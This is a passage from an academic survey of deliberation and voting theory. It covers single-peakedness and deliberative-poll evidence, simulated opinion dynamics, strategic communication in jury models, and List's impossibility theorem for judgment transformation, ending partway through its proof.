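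Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, examine the proposal's requirements further. Sahrani (2025) summarizes their argument in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The dimension must mean something to people, or they could not discuss it. It must also set two considerations against each other, since people who cared about only one would simply agree. The two considerations must be mutually exclusive, because somebody who accepted both might start to value a balance between them, which would be a further dimension. Everyone must also agree on where each option falls on the dimension. The theory was meant to avoid relying on unanimity, but these conditions require a good deal of unanimity about other things.

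List replies that weaker conditions than single-peakedness also rule out cycles. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that cycles cannot arise if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This condition does not require a single shared dimension. But List concedes that it is harder to explain why discussion would bring about Sen's condition than why it would lead people to a shared dimension. Whichever condition holds, it holds only for the options people have discussed, and a new option can bring cycles back.

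Cycles become less likely as more of a group's members fit the same line, so the fit does not have to be perfect. Researchers can measure whether discussion moves people onto a shared line.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues looked for the effect in nine deliberative polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Researchers interview a random sample of the public and send balanced briefing materials to those who will take part. Participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning panels of experts and policy makers, then answer the original questions again. Moderators try not to steer anyone towards or away from a consensus. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity and whether Australia should become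 a republic.

The measure was *proximity to single-peakedness*, the largest share of participants whose rankings are all single-peaked on one common line:

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the size of the largest group whose rankings fit a single line. In the energy example above, $S$ is 2/3 before the discussion and 1 afterwards. When nobody's ranking contains ties, $S$ cannot fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four or 2/15 with five, because some line always fits at least that share of the participants.

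| How much public attention the issue had had | Issues | Average $S$ before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, sharing of property-tax revenue) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (broader goals for electricity supply) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High (Australian republic, British monarchy, an airport) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Over all thirteen issues, $S$ rose by 0.101 on average, so about one participant in ten joined the largest group. List and colleagues had predicted the difference between the rows, since people have already discussed prominent issues in everyday life and a weekend adds little. The biggest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came in New Haven, Connecticut, where 132 people discussed whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they had an obvious order.

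Greater agreement on the best option does not explain these results. List and colleagues measured this agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This index fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues. The decline counts against the idea that rational discussion tends towards unanimity, at least when the discussion lasts only a weekend.

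In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half of the participants discussed the airport first and the tax issue second, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, $S$ on the tax issue rose largely or entirely while that half was discussing it. The briefing materials or conversations at home are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the rise.

List and colleagues also split the participants on ten of the issues by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. $S$ rose by an average of 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest, and it rose more for the better informed on every issue. This counts against the suspicion that participants were just copying rankings from politicians they liked, which could also produce single-peaked preferences. It is weaker evidence than the New Haven experiment, though, because people who end up well informed may differ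 from the others in many ways besides what they learned that weekend.

Part of the rise may also come from people making up their minds. Under the definition List and colleagues use, somebody with two equal favourites does not have single-peaked preferences, so $S$ can rise when people settle on one. In one of the Texas polls, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice among the electricity policies before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. Among those with a single favourite, the share who fitted the largest group fell from about 63% to 58%, whereas $S$ rose from 0.405 to 0.556. The same rough calculation for all thirteen issues cuts the average rise from ten percentage points to about five. The share still rises from 57% to 82% on the New Haven tax issue, but it falls slightly on electricity policies in four of the six Texas polls. Making up one's mind may well be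 a benefit of discussion, but it isn't the same as coming to share a dimension with other people.

The polls also provide no example of discussion removing a cycle, because all thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend. Discussion did change which option won on eight of the thirteen. In Australia, the number of participants whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209 out of 343, and that option replaced a directly elected president as the Condorcet winner. The line that fitted most people changed too. Before the weekend, direct election was in the middle, between an appointed president and the Queen. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle. $S$ fell from 0.828 to 0.776, partly because some of the less informed participants still fitted the old line. $S$ can therefore fall while a group is moving from one line to another.

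List and colleagues claim only that deliberation protects against cycles that might have occurred. They support this with a million randomly generated profiles, in which cycles were rarer the higher $S$ was. The argument is fair, but it rests on the simulated profiles, since the thirteen real ones had no cycle at the top to remove. William Riker had granted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent cycles, but he expected such a view only on "issues of minor importance". The polls partly support his view, because the effect was missing on the three most prominent issues. List and colleagues answer that an issue can be important without being prominent. How Texas generates its electricity, for example, is surely important, even though few people had been arguing about it.

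### Simulated discussions and stubborn members

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussions on a computer and found that talking can also create cycles. In their model, members take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every other member may move to a ranking that lies between their own and the announced one. How far they move depends on a bias $b$ between 0 and 1, the weight they give to their own opinion. A member with ranking $r$ who hears ranking $a$ adopts the ranking $r'$ that minimises

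$$\sqrt{b\,d(r,r')^2+(1-b)\,d(a,r')^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two rankings. A round ends when everyone has spoken once.

Rafiee Rad and Roy found that discussion tended to bring preferences closer to *single-plateaued*, which is like single-peaked but allows a person several equal favourites next to one another. They argue that this is the condition that matters when people can express indifference, as many participants in the deliberative polls did. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to make the group's preferences incoherent.

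Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 voters who had strict rankings of three options. The 5,400 discussions used biases from 0.45 to 0.99 and three ways of measuring distance. Below a bias of about 0.73, no cycles remained at the end under any measure. Between 0.73 and 0.85, discussions using one of the measures produced cycles even from profiles that had none at the start, and exactly three different rankings were left each time.

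The formula shows where those cycles could come from. Under that measure, the distance between two strict rankings depends on how many pairs of options they order differently, so $d$ can be that number. In one example, the bias is 0.8 and a member ranks the options A, B, C.

- If this member hears the exact reverse, C, B, A, the two disagree on all three pairs. Staying put gives 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 under the root sign. Giving way on one pair gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, which is lower, so the member moves.
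- If the member hears B, C, A, they disagree on two pairs. Staying put gives 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, and giving way on one pair gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 1² = 1.0, so the member stays.

Members with this bias give way only to someone who holds the exact opposite view. Once no two members hold opposite rankings, nobody moves again. The six possible rankings form three opposite pairs, so at most three rankings can survive together. Some of these sets of three produce no cycle, but the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle can also survive, because none of them is the reverse of another. Discussion can therefore lead a group into Condorcet's cycle and leave it there. Members with a lower bias would keep moving until the cycle broke up. Those with a bias above about 0.83 would never move, so discussion would have no effect on them.

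It is hard to judge how far this applies to people. People in a meeting don't compute distances between rankings, and cycles arose from acyclic starting points under one distance measure and within a narrow range of biases. But the result does show that discussion can fail to help even when everyone gives honest opinions and follows a consistent rule for changing their mind.

Sahrani explains why the simulations also give only weak support to the optimistic view. The members in the model have only rankings. They have no idea of what the options have in common or what the dispute is about, and they move towards whatever ranking they hear. When their preferences become more single-peaked, it is because they are moving towards agreement on the options themselves. Rafiee Rad and Roy likewise note that their results do not depend on members' agreeing about a dimension. So their model cannot test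 the mechanism that List and his co-authors propose.

Sahrani tried to build one that could. Each member has opinions on a list of policies and beliefs about where each candidate stands on them, and ranks the candidates by how close their positions seem to the member's own. In each round, members replace their opinions and beliefs with a weighted average of everyone's, giving more weight to the people they trust. This separates agreement about what to do from agreement about where the candidates stand. In simulations based on opinions from America in One Room, a large deliberative event held before the 2020 US presidential election, cycles became rarer and preferences rapidly became more single-peaked.

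The model did not predict individuals well, however. A participant's score before the event was a better guide to their score afterwards than anything the model produced, and over many rounds the model pulled people much closer together than they actually moved. Sahrani also had to invent the candidates, because the event did not ask anybody to rank options. The list of policies is fixed at the start, so if the dispute is about something that isn't on the list, simulated members can never discover it, although real people might. The model still leaves out the first of List's three steps, finding the dimension.

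### When persuading people backfires

This assumes that people say what they think during the discussion. Single-peaked preferences remove the incentive to lie in the final vote, but they don't prevent earlier lies. Sahrani gives an example within Rafiee Rad and Roy's model. One member, who never changes position, ranks the options A, B, C, and the others all rank them B, A, C. The others give their own view slightly more weight than whatever they hear. If the first member is honest, the two rankings differ on only one pair and nobody changes position. If the first member exaggerates by claiming to rank them A, C, B, the others move to the ranking halfway between that and their own, which is the first member's true ranking of A, B, C.

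The example reflects a general theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. When at least three options can win, any non-dictatorial rule that always picks one winner will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting a ranking. Sahrani points out that if a discussion turns starting positions into final ones in a fixed way, the discussion and the vote together amount to a single rule, and the theorem applies to it.

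In *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, Adachi, Chung and Kurihara identify a problem that remains even when everyone is completely honest. They propose that if some people change their preferences towards those of others who have persuaded them, the vote should not leave all the persuaders worse off than if there had been no discussion. If it could, people would have a reason to keep good arguments to themselves.

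Waseda University's *Novel Challenges to the Interaction between "Deliberation" and "Voting"* (2023), a summary of the research for the public, illustrates the problem with a vote that would have chosen a park but chooses a road after the park's supporters win people over. This can happen under a familiar rule, in which the top two options go to a runoff if none gets a majority of first choices. Suppose 17 people are using this rule to choose between a park, a library and a road.

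| Voters | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | park, library, road | park, library, road |
| 2 | library, park, road | park, library, road |
| 4 | library, road, park | library, road, park |
| 5 | road, park, library | road, park, library |

Before the discussion, the park and the library have six first choices each and the road has five. The road drops out, and the park beats the library by 11 to 6. During the discussion, the six park supporters persuade the two people in the second row to adopt their full ranking. The park now has eight first choices, the road five and the library four, so the library drops out. Its four remaining supporters prefer the road to the park, and the road wins by 9 to 8. Persuading two people to agree with them has changed the winner from the park supporters' favourite option to the one they like least.

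Runoffs are known for this kind of behaviour, but Adachi and colleagues prove that no voting rule can avoid it while also meeting two other conditions. The first, Weak Pareto, is that the group never chooses an option if there is another that everybody prefers. The second is that no member is a "universal vetoer", someone who can always secure their best or second-best option whatever the others prefer, even if they are not a dictator. Their condition on persuasion is fairly modest, since any rule that never rewards strategic voting satisfies it.

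Adachi and colleagues describe two ways out, each with a drawback. A group could weaken the first of the other conditions and require only that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. For example, it could keep a default option unless everyone has the same favourite. But suppose the default is to leave a site derelict, and everyone would rather have either a park or a library. If they disagree about which is better, the site stays derelict, although the discussion has shown that nobody wants that. The group could instead tolerate a universal vetoer, but this gives up political equality.

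Single-peaked preferences partly avoid this problem. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line both before and after the discussion, and an odd number of people vote on pairs of options, the median voter's favourite wins each time. For the median to move to the right, at least one person's favourite must have moved to the new median or beyond it. If that person moved towards a persuader's favourite without overshooting it, the persuader's favourite is also at the new median or to its right, so the persuader prefers the new result and the condition holds. But the condition compares this result with the result of a vote without discussion, so people must have shared the line beforehand, and the main reason for holding the discussion was that they might not have. In the park example, no line fits the voters at either stage, because each of the three options is somebody's last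 choice.

The theorem shows that every rule meeting the other two conditions will sometimes leave people worse off for having persuaded others, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether anyone would foresee it. Before deciding to keep quiet, the six park supporters would have to know how the other eleven people ranked all three options and which of them could be persuaded. Some supporters might keep arguing anyway, if they thought they owed their neighbours the truth about the park.

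## The view that deliberation is an exchange of information among players

If the park's supporters keep quiet because winning people over might help the road, they are choosing what to say for its effect on the vote. Game theorists analyse discussion in general this way. People come to a meeting with their own aims, so a theory of discussion has to explain when they have reason to tell the truth. Landa and Meirowitz (2009), in *Game Theory, Information, and Deliberative Democracy*, contend that game theory is particularly well suited to working out the effects of deliberative institutions, and that deliberative theory cannot make progress without engaging with it.

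Landa and Meirowitz call for a broad notion of rationality and diverse motives, so a player may care about fairness as well as personal gain. But people who all want a fair result can still disagree about how much evidence is enough to act on, and this can tempt them to lie. In *Deliberative democracy or market democracy*, Meirowitz (2005) found the problem pervasive, because people who expect their preferences to be in the minority have an incentive to misrepresent what they know.

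### Three jurors who talk before they vote

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show how the incentive works with a jury of three.

1. The jury must acquit or convict a defendant, who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.
2. Each juror privately receives a *signal*, a piece of evidence that points to guilt or innocence and is right with probability $p$, which is more than one half.
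3. Each juror also has a private bias towards acquittal. Someone with a high bias wants to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, and someone with a low bias wants to convict if at least one does. Jurors know their own bias, and think each of the others has a high bias with probability $q$.
4. The jurors hold a straw poll, in which they all announce their signals at once. The announcements are *cheap talk*, meaning that they cost nothing to make and nobody can check them.
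5. They vote. Conviction takes two votes under majority rule and three under unanimity rule.

If every juror announced their signal honestly, the jury would make the best use of its evidence. The question is whether honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that no juror would gain by acting differently while the others stayed honest.

Suppose Dana has a low bias and an innocent signal, and the other two jurors are honest. She is considering whether to announce a guilty signal. Under majority rule, this lie changes the verdict in only two situations:

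- Both of the others have a high bias and guilty signals. They would acquit if Dana were honest, and her lie makes them convict. Since two of the three signals point to guilt, Dana wants a conviction, so the lie helps her.
- Both of the others have a low bias and innocent signals. Her lie makes them convict a defendant whom nobody on the jury would convict if they knew all the evidence, so it hurts her.

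If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.5, the lie helps with a probability of 4% and hurts with a probability of 13%. Dana should tell the truth. In general, honesty is best for her when

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2 \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{p^3+(1-p)^3}$$

The right-hand side gets smaller as signals become more reliable, because Dana's own innocent signal is then better evidence that the others also have innocent signals. If $q$ is 0.6, for example, $p$ has to be at least about 0.74. The mirror-image condition applies to a juror with a high bias and a guilty signal.

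Under a unanimity rule, the lie is safe. If the other two turn out to have innocent signals, Dana can still free the defendant by voting to acquit. The lie also helps more often, because a single high-bias juror can now block a conviction she wants. With the same numbers, it helps with a probability of 12% and never hurts, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

Dana is honest under majority rule here only because she doesn't know the others' biases. If she knew that both had a high bias, the only possible situation would be the one in which lying helps, so she would lie under majority rule too. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that when jurors know one another's biases and the biases differ, full honesty fails under every voting rule.

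Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general version of the result about unanimity. Everyone can be fully honest under unanimity rule only if all members, whatever their biases, would always agree on the best option once they had all the evidence. In that case they can be honest under any other threshold too. The proof assumes that people agree about which option a signal favours, but they can disagree about how strongly it does. People often see what they hope to see in evidence, but this would presumably make sharing even harder.

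This goes against the common intuition that people share information most fully when they all have to agree. It also gives deliberative theorists an unexpected reason to discourage appeals to self-interest, because if everyone had to declare their interests before speaking, the group would lose the uncertainty that makes honesty possible.

The theorem is only about complete honesty, though, and people may still share some of what they know under unanimity rule. Majority rule doesn't guarantee honesty even when honesty is an equilibrium. Because talk can affect the decision only if people listen, there is always another equilibrium in which nobody listens and so nobody has a reason to say anything informative. In an earlier paper, *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (2002), Austen-Smith and Feddersen compared the two rules more broadly in a similar three-person committee. On balance, majority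 rule led to more sharing and fewer mistakes. Under unanimity rule, talking could even produce mistakes that the committee would not have made by voting without discussion.

### When the voting rule stops mattering

Besides taking a straw poll, jurors might speak in turn, hold several rounds of discussion or confer in private. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any form of communication and ask which outcomes a jury could reach in equilibrium. For a jury of $n$ people, they prove that all rules requiring between 2 and $n-1$ votes to convict can produce the same set of outcomes. The two unanimity rules, one requiring all $n$ votes to convict and the other requiring all $n$ to acquit, can produce only outcomes from that set, and sometimes not all of them.

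The proof starts from an outcome that a jury can reach under one threshold. The jurors instead report what they know to an impartial mediator, who works out the verdict that the original procedure would have given and tells everybody to vote for it. When all the others vote the same way, no single juror can change the result, whether conviction takes five or nine of the twelve votes. The jurors must still be willing to report honestly, but their willingness depends on how their reports affect the verdict, not on the threshold. One round of public announcements can replace the mediator.

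One of Gerardi and Yariv's examples has four jurors, each with a signal that is right three times out of four. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if guilt is more than 40% likely, and Jurors 3 and 4 if it is more than 60% likely. One possible plan is to convict whenever at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. If conviction takes two votes, the jurors can carry out this plan without talking, because the first three can vote according to their signals while Juror 4 always votes to acquit. If conviction takes three votes, carrying out the plan without talking would require Juror 4 to always vote to convict. She won't, because guilt is only 50% likely when her signal is innocent and her vote is decisive.

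Talking solves this problem. The mediator collects the signals and tells everyone to convict if the plan calls for it. If Juror 4 has an innocent signal and is told to convict, she can infer that at least two of the others have guilty signals. Guilt is then about 64% likely, so she is willing to convict.

Gerardi and Yariv's theorem extends to more than two options, as long as no single voter has a veto. It covers both counting first places and choosing the Condorcet winner. These two methods gave different winners in the earlier example with 100 voters. If those voters can talk first, the theorem implies that either method could give either winner.

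This result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem counts some strange behaviour as an equilibrium. Suppose nine of twelve jurors want to acquit, three want to convict, and none has anything to learn from the others. All twelve voting to convict is still an equilibrium under every threshold from 2 to 11, because no juror can change the verdict alone. Austen-Smith and Feddersen objected to an earlier version of the theorem on these grounds. In their example, four of seven voters prefer x and three prefer y. If people vote as though their own vote might be decisive, x wins under majority rule but loses if it needs five votes.

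Gerardi and Yariv answer that the equivalence holds even without such self-defeating votes, under two conditions. The others' information must be able to persuade any juror either way, and each juror's own information must sometimes change which option that juror prefers. They think American jury selection, which removes people who could not judge the evidence fairly, roughly ensures both. A parliament full of committed partisans would not meet the conditions. The result also covers only what a group could achieve if it found the right way to talk. It does not guarantee that the group will use all its members' information or settle on a good equilibrium among the many available.

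### Whether a reason is a piece of information

In the example of the Southtown bridge, the third member noticed that the engineer's report was about a different bridge. If his remark were cheap talk, the others could not check it against the report's front page and could only ask themselves whether he had a motive to lie. Austen-Smith and Feddersen accept that people can check some of what they hear in a debate. They treat cheap talk as a benchmark because if people can communicate credibly when lying carries no penalty, they can also do so when it does.

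Minozzi, Neblo and Siegel (2010), in *A Theory of Deliberation as Interactive Reasoning*, argue that game-theoretic models leave out the exchange of reasons, which they consider a more basic fault than assuming that everyone is strategic. They define a reason as a statement that can serve as both a premise and a conclusion, so people can ask what supports it and what follows from it. In a game-theoretic model, a piece of information only changes someone's beliefs about the consequences of a decision, and nobody can challenge it. If two people have information pointing in opposite directions, they can weigh one piece against the other but cannot discuss why the pieces conflict.

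Minozzi and colleagues sketch a computer model of what they think is missing. Simulated participants can assert a statement, withdraw one, challenge somebody else's, or ask whether and why another participant believes something. A challenged participant must either give up the claim or offer a reason against the challenger's reason. In one run of 100 rounds, three participants discussed whether somebody was guilty, with positive scores for belief in guilt and negative scores for disbelief. Their scores went from 0.9, −0.5 and −0.7 to 1.0, −1.0 and −1.0. The participants had acquired some reasons for their views and had moved further apart. A single run with arbitrary settings is weak evidence about discussion in general, and Minozzi and colleagues present it only as a sign that such a theory is possible.

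Game theorists have partly answered the objection, in some cases before Minozzi and colleagues raised it. Hafer and Landa (2007), in *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech*, drop the assumption that people have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Listeners in their model accept an argument because it follows from what they already believe, whether or not they trust the speaker. Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, compares this to seeing the solution to a puzzle, which can be hard to find but easy to recognise. Neither the speaker nor the listener knows beforehand which arguments will convince the listener.

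In Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, every listener has a true ideal policy somewhere between 0 on the left and 1 on the right, but doesn't know exactly where. An argument is *active* if the listener already knows whether it is convincing and *latent* if the listener will find out only on hearing it. Suppose $r$ of a listener's active arguments favour the right and $l$ favour the left. If all positions seemed equally likely to begin with, the listener's best estimate of the ideal policy is

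$$\frac{r+1}{r+l+2}$$

With one active argument on each side, this estimate is 0.5. If the listener hears a right-wing argument and finds it convincing, the estimate rises to 0.6. If the listener finds it unconvincing, the estimate drops to 0.4, because the listener has learned that a possible reason for the right-wing policy doesn't work for them. Making an argument is therefore risky, and a speaker may prefer to say nothing.

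Hafer and Landa illustrate the risk with a legislature choosing a tax rate of 18%, 25% or 38%. It will vote on 18% against 38%, and then on the winner against 25%. Libby wants a high rate and Rich a low one, and either could raise the same new argument. If neither does, 38% will beat 18% and then lose to 25%. When the rules allow debate only before the first vote, both stay silent, since each prefers a certain 25% to a gamble between 18% and 38%.

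If debate can restart before the second vote, Libby has nothing to lose by raising the argument then, because 18% has already been eliminated. Rich foresees this and raises it before the first vote, while 18% still has a chance. The legislators hear the argument at the start only because the rules would have allowed it later. Hafer and Landa prove that when there are only two options, debate always brings out every argument that could change the result, because a speaker on the losing side has nothing to lose by trying one.

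According to Landa, speakers also risk less by arguing when listeners draw no conclusions from arguments that fail to convince them. Such listeners may therefore hear more arguments and end up better informed, but only if they hear both sides. Someone who leans towards a policy and hears only its supporters may keep favouring it, even if none of their arguments is convincing and an opponent's argument would have been. Dickson, Hafer and Landa have used a laboratory experiment to study speakers' willingness to argue.

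These models meet part of the objection, because listeners can judge an argument on its merits. But in the 2015 model each argument is either convincing or unconvincing to a given listener, and that never changes. Nobody can ask for a further reason or answer a challenge. A game theorist could reply that some purposes don't require such detail. To show why the tax debate should restart between votes, Hafer and Landa needed to know what each speaker stood to gain, not how the argument worked. That is a good defence of the models as a guide to designing institutions, but they still explain little about how one person's reasoning corrects another's.

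### Sharing and absorbing evidence

People also fail to pass on what they know because they can't find the words, or because the others don't understand. In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) leave motives aside and study how evidence spreads through a group. They regard this as a complement to game theory, which typically uses people's motives to predict how they will talk. Dietrich and Spiekermann take the way people talk as given and predict how well they will vote. Some partly game-theoretic work, such as Chung and Duggan's debate game, also looks at how information moves.

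In the basic model, one of two options is correct. Evidence comes from a set $S$ of sources, such as a witness's report, a legal argument or the look on a defendant's face. Each source has a number, which is positive if it supports one option and negative if it supports the other. Members add up the numbers for the sources they have and vote for the option the total supports. During discussion, each member has some probability of sharing each of their sources, and each of the others has some probability of taking in a source that is shared.

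According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, a vote can misuse a group's evidence in three ways. It overcounts evidence that many people have. It gives everyone the same weight, even if some have much stronger evidence than others. And it can miss evidence that is informative only in combination. For instance, one member of Southtown's committee might know which name is on the report and another might know the bridge's official name, but only the two facts together reveal the mistake. Discussion can help with all three problems.

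Their two theorems revise a classic result. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters are independently more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that evidence can be misleading, so even someone who had all of it might be wrong. If the numbers are normally distributed around 1 or −1, depending on which option is correct, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that such a person is right is

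$$p_{\text{ideal}}=\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{|S|}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $|S|$ is the number of sources. With five sources and a standard deviation of 2, this is about 0.87. No majority can do better, with or without discussion.

Under the theorem for voting without discussion, a growing group approaches this limit if every member is likely enough to have each source. With five sources, the probability must be above 0.87 (it is a coincidence that the two numbers match). At that level, more than half of the members can be expected to have all five, and they outvote the rest. The theorem for voting after discussion has a much weaker requirement, because members can learn what they lacked from the discussion. A starting probability of only 0.2 for each source is enough if members absorb 85% of what others share and new members keep contributing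 as the group grows.

In a small group, discussion can make things worse. Suppose three members each have one source, and positive numbers support the correct option.

| | Total before discussion | Total if only Member 3 shares | Total if everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Member 2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −3 | +1 |

Before the discussion, the majority is right. If everyone shares their evidence, everyone ends up right, but if only Member 3 manages to share, everyone ends up wrong because one misleading piece of evidence now counts three times.

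Using simulations, mostly of groups of nine, Dietrich and Spiekermann identified four circumstances in which discussion can make a majority less likely to be right:

- Members start with entirely separate evidence, so their errors were independent before they talked.
- They share very little but absorb nearly everything.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

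The cause each time is that a few pieces of evidence spread widely and the vote overcounts them. This is close to Elster's worry that errors which spread through a group do not cancel out. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that everyone share a good deal of evidence and that no kind of evidence have an advantage, but they don't think everyone needs to take an equal part. They conjecture that this kind of discussion improves a group's decisions from any plausible starting point. They have not proved the conjecture, but the simulations support it.

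### What the discussion cannot change

In all these models, discussion leaves members' basic aims unchanged. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002) make this explicit by distinguishing people's primitive preferences, which are about consequences, from their induced preferences, which are about what to do. Members of their committee give weight $\lambda$ to their private interest and $1-\lambda$ to the common good. If $\pi$ is the probability that option x is the fairer one, someone whose private interest favours x values x at $\lambda+(1-\lambda)\pi$ and y at $(1-\lambda)(1-\pi)$. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, this person supports x if $\pi$ is above 0.375 and y if it is below. Discussion can change $\pi$ and therefore the person's vote, but it cannot change the private interest or the weight.

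In Hafer and Landa's models, listeners discover a position they already held without knowing it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's voters all want the correct option from the start and never stop wanting it. Even the simulated participants of Minozzi and colleagues, who form new opinions, keep the same motives and take those opinions from a list of statements that the modellers supplied.

Deliberative theorists such as Cohen expect discussion to change people's aims as well as their beliefs. Austen-Smith and Feddersen reply that it is unclear how this would happen, or how an observer could distinguish it from a change of belief. Suppose someone who wanted to be as rich as possible now wants only as much wealth as fellow citizens would accept. This person may have acquired a new aim, or may always have cared what others thought and only now learned what they would accept. The challenge is fair, because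 the person's votes would look the same in both cases.

The options also stay the same. Austen-Smith and Feddersen acknowledge that Condorcet saw preparing the agenda as perhaps the most important purpose of discussion. He wrote in 1793 that an assembly could hardly draft its motions without discussion. Austen-Smith and Feddersen still consider two given options a natural place to start. In work from 1990, Austen-Smith had let committee members set the agenda, but their proposals came from a policy space already described in the model.

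Dietrich and Spiekermann point out a more general obstacle. In standard game theory, all players know from the beginning what everyone could do, so nobody can learn something they had never considered possible. An emerging branch of game theory tries to relax this assumption. In a more general version of their model, a group can discover evidence that none of its members had at the start, but it still votes on the same two options.

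In Follett's example of the library window, a game theorist could treat what the two readers learned about each other as information, so assuming fixed aims would leave out little. But assuming fixed options would rule out the solution they found.

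## Can a rule stand in for what discussion does to positions?

One objection to contrasting aggregation with deliberation is that deliberation, like voting, is a function of the conditions it starts from. A game theorist who knew all the participants' aims, evidence and strategies could work out in advance how their discussion would end. More generally, let $s$ be a complete description of a group before its meeting, including the members' positions, evidence and tempers, and who will speak first. If $s$ determines the group's decision, then that decision is $f(s)$ for some function $f$. If chance plays a part, a modeller can add the chance events to $s$. So being a function can't be what is wrong with aggregation.

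The objection is correct that the outcome of a discussion is a function of its starting conditions $s$, but that doesn't make discussion an aggregation rule. An aggregation rule takes only a profile as input, whereas $s$ contains everything that could affect the outcome. As the example of the three judges showed, a function that describes a discussion needs more input than the profile.

Even if a function exists, a group may not be able to use it. In practice, a rule can replace a discussion only if somebody can fill in its inputs without holding the discussion. In Southtown, nobody organising a vote would have known to include the front page of the engineer's report.

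So the dispute has to be about which inputs the function takes and which conditions it obeys. *Modelling Democratic Deliberation* (Goldbach 2015), a master's thesis in logic, gives each member knowledge and beliefs, a perspective (the properties of the options that matter to that member) and a ranking that follows from these. Deliberation is an operation that pools everyone's information and perspectives, which may change the rankings. Two groups that start with identical rankings can therefore end with different ones. The operation is still a function, but a ballot that asks only for rankings would not collect all the inputs it needs. The operation is also highly idealised, because everyone shares all their information and perspectives.

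### A function from positions to positions

Christian List instead limited the input to members' positions and asked what conditions the function could meet. He set out the model in a working paper, *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments* (List, 2007), and published it as *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (List, 2011). The change to "communication" fits the model, which covers indoctrination and blind imitation of a leader as well as reasoned debate.

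The positions are yes or no judgments on connected propositions. Let $X$ be the agenda, which contains each proposition and its negation, and let $J_i$ be the set of propositions that member $i$ accepts. From the profile $(J_1,\dots,J_n)$, a *judgment transformation function* $T$ produces a new profile, with one set for each member, instead of a single set for the group:

$$T(J_1,\dots,J_n)=(J^*_1,\dots,J^*_n)$$

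List considers five conditions on $T$:

- **Universal domain.** $T$ accepts every profile in which each $J_i$ is consistent and complete. A complete set contains either each proposition or its negation.
- **Rational co-domain.** Every $J^*_i$ is also consistent and complete.
- **Consensus preservation.** If all members agree about everything beforehand, nothing changes, so $T(J,\dots,J)=(J,\dots,J)$.
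- **Minimal relevance.** Members don't always ignore their own starting judgments. For each $i$ there are two profiles that differ only in $J_i$ and lead to different sets $J^*_i$.
- **Systematicity.** Whether a member accepts a proposition afterwards depends only on who accepted that proposition beforehand, and in the same way for every proposition. In symbols, each member $i$ has a fixed collection $W_i$ of groups, and for every proposition $r$ in $X$, $r\in J^*_i$ if and only if $\{j: r\in J_j\}\in W_i$.

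A weaker version of the last condition, called *independence*, lets the collection $W_i$ vary from one proposition to another.

Only the identity function, under which nobody changes their mind, meets all five conditions. This theorem holds for any agenda whose propositions have fairly ordinary logical connections.

### Why nobody moves

The contract case is small enough for a complete proof. Let $p$ be "there was an obligation" and $q$ be "the defendant did the act". The defendant is liable if and only if "$p$ and $q$" is true. Judge 1 accepts $p$ and $q$, Judge 2 accepts only $q$, and Judge 3 accepts only $p$. Let the listener be any one of the judges, and let $W$ be the collection of groups whose support makes the listener accept a proposition.

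1. If a group accepts $p$, everyone outside the group accepts "not $p$". The listener has to end up with exactly one of the two. So for any group, either it or the group of everyone else is in $W$, but not both.
2. Suppose no single judge is in $W$. By step 1, every pair of judges then is. Judges 1 and 3 accept $p$, and Judges 1 and 2 accept $q$, so the listener comes to accept both. But only Judge 1 accepts "$p$ and $q$", so the listener rejects it. These judgments are inconsistent, so at least one single judge must be in $W$. Call this judge the leader.
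3. A second single judge cannot be in $W$. If one were, consider a profile in which only the leader accepts $p$ and only the second judge accepts $q$. The listener would accept both. Yet all three judges reject "$p$ and $q$", and by consensus preservation a proposition that everyone accepts stays accepted, so the listener would also have to reject it.
4. It follows from steps 1 and 3 that $W$ consists of exactly those groups that include the leader. The listener therefore copies all the leader's judgments.
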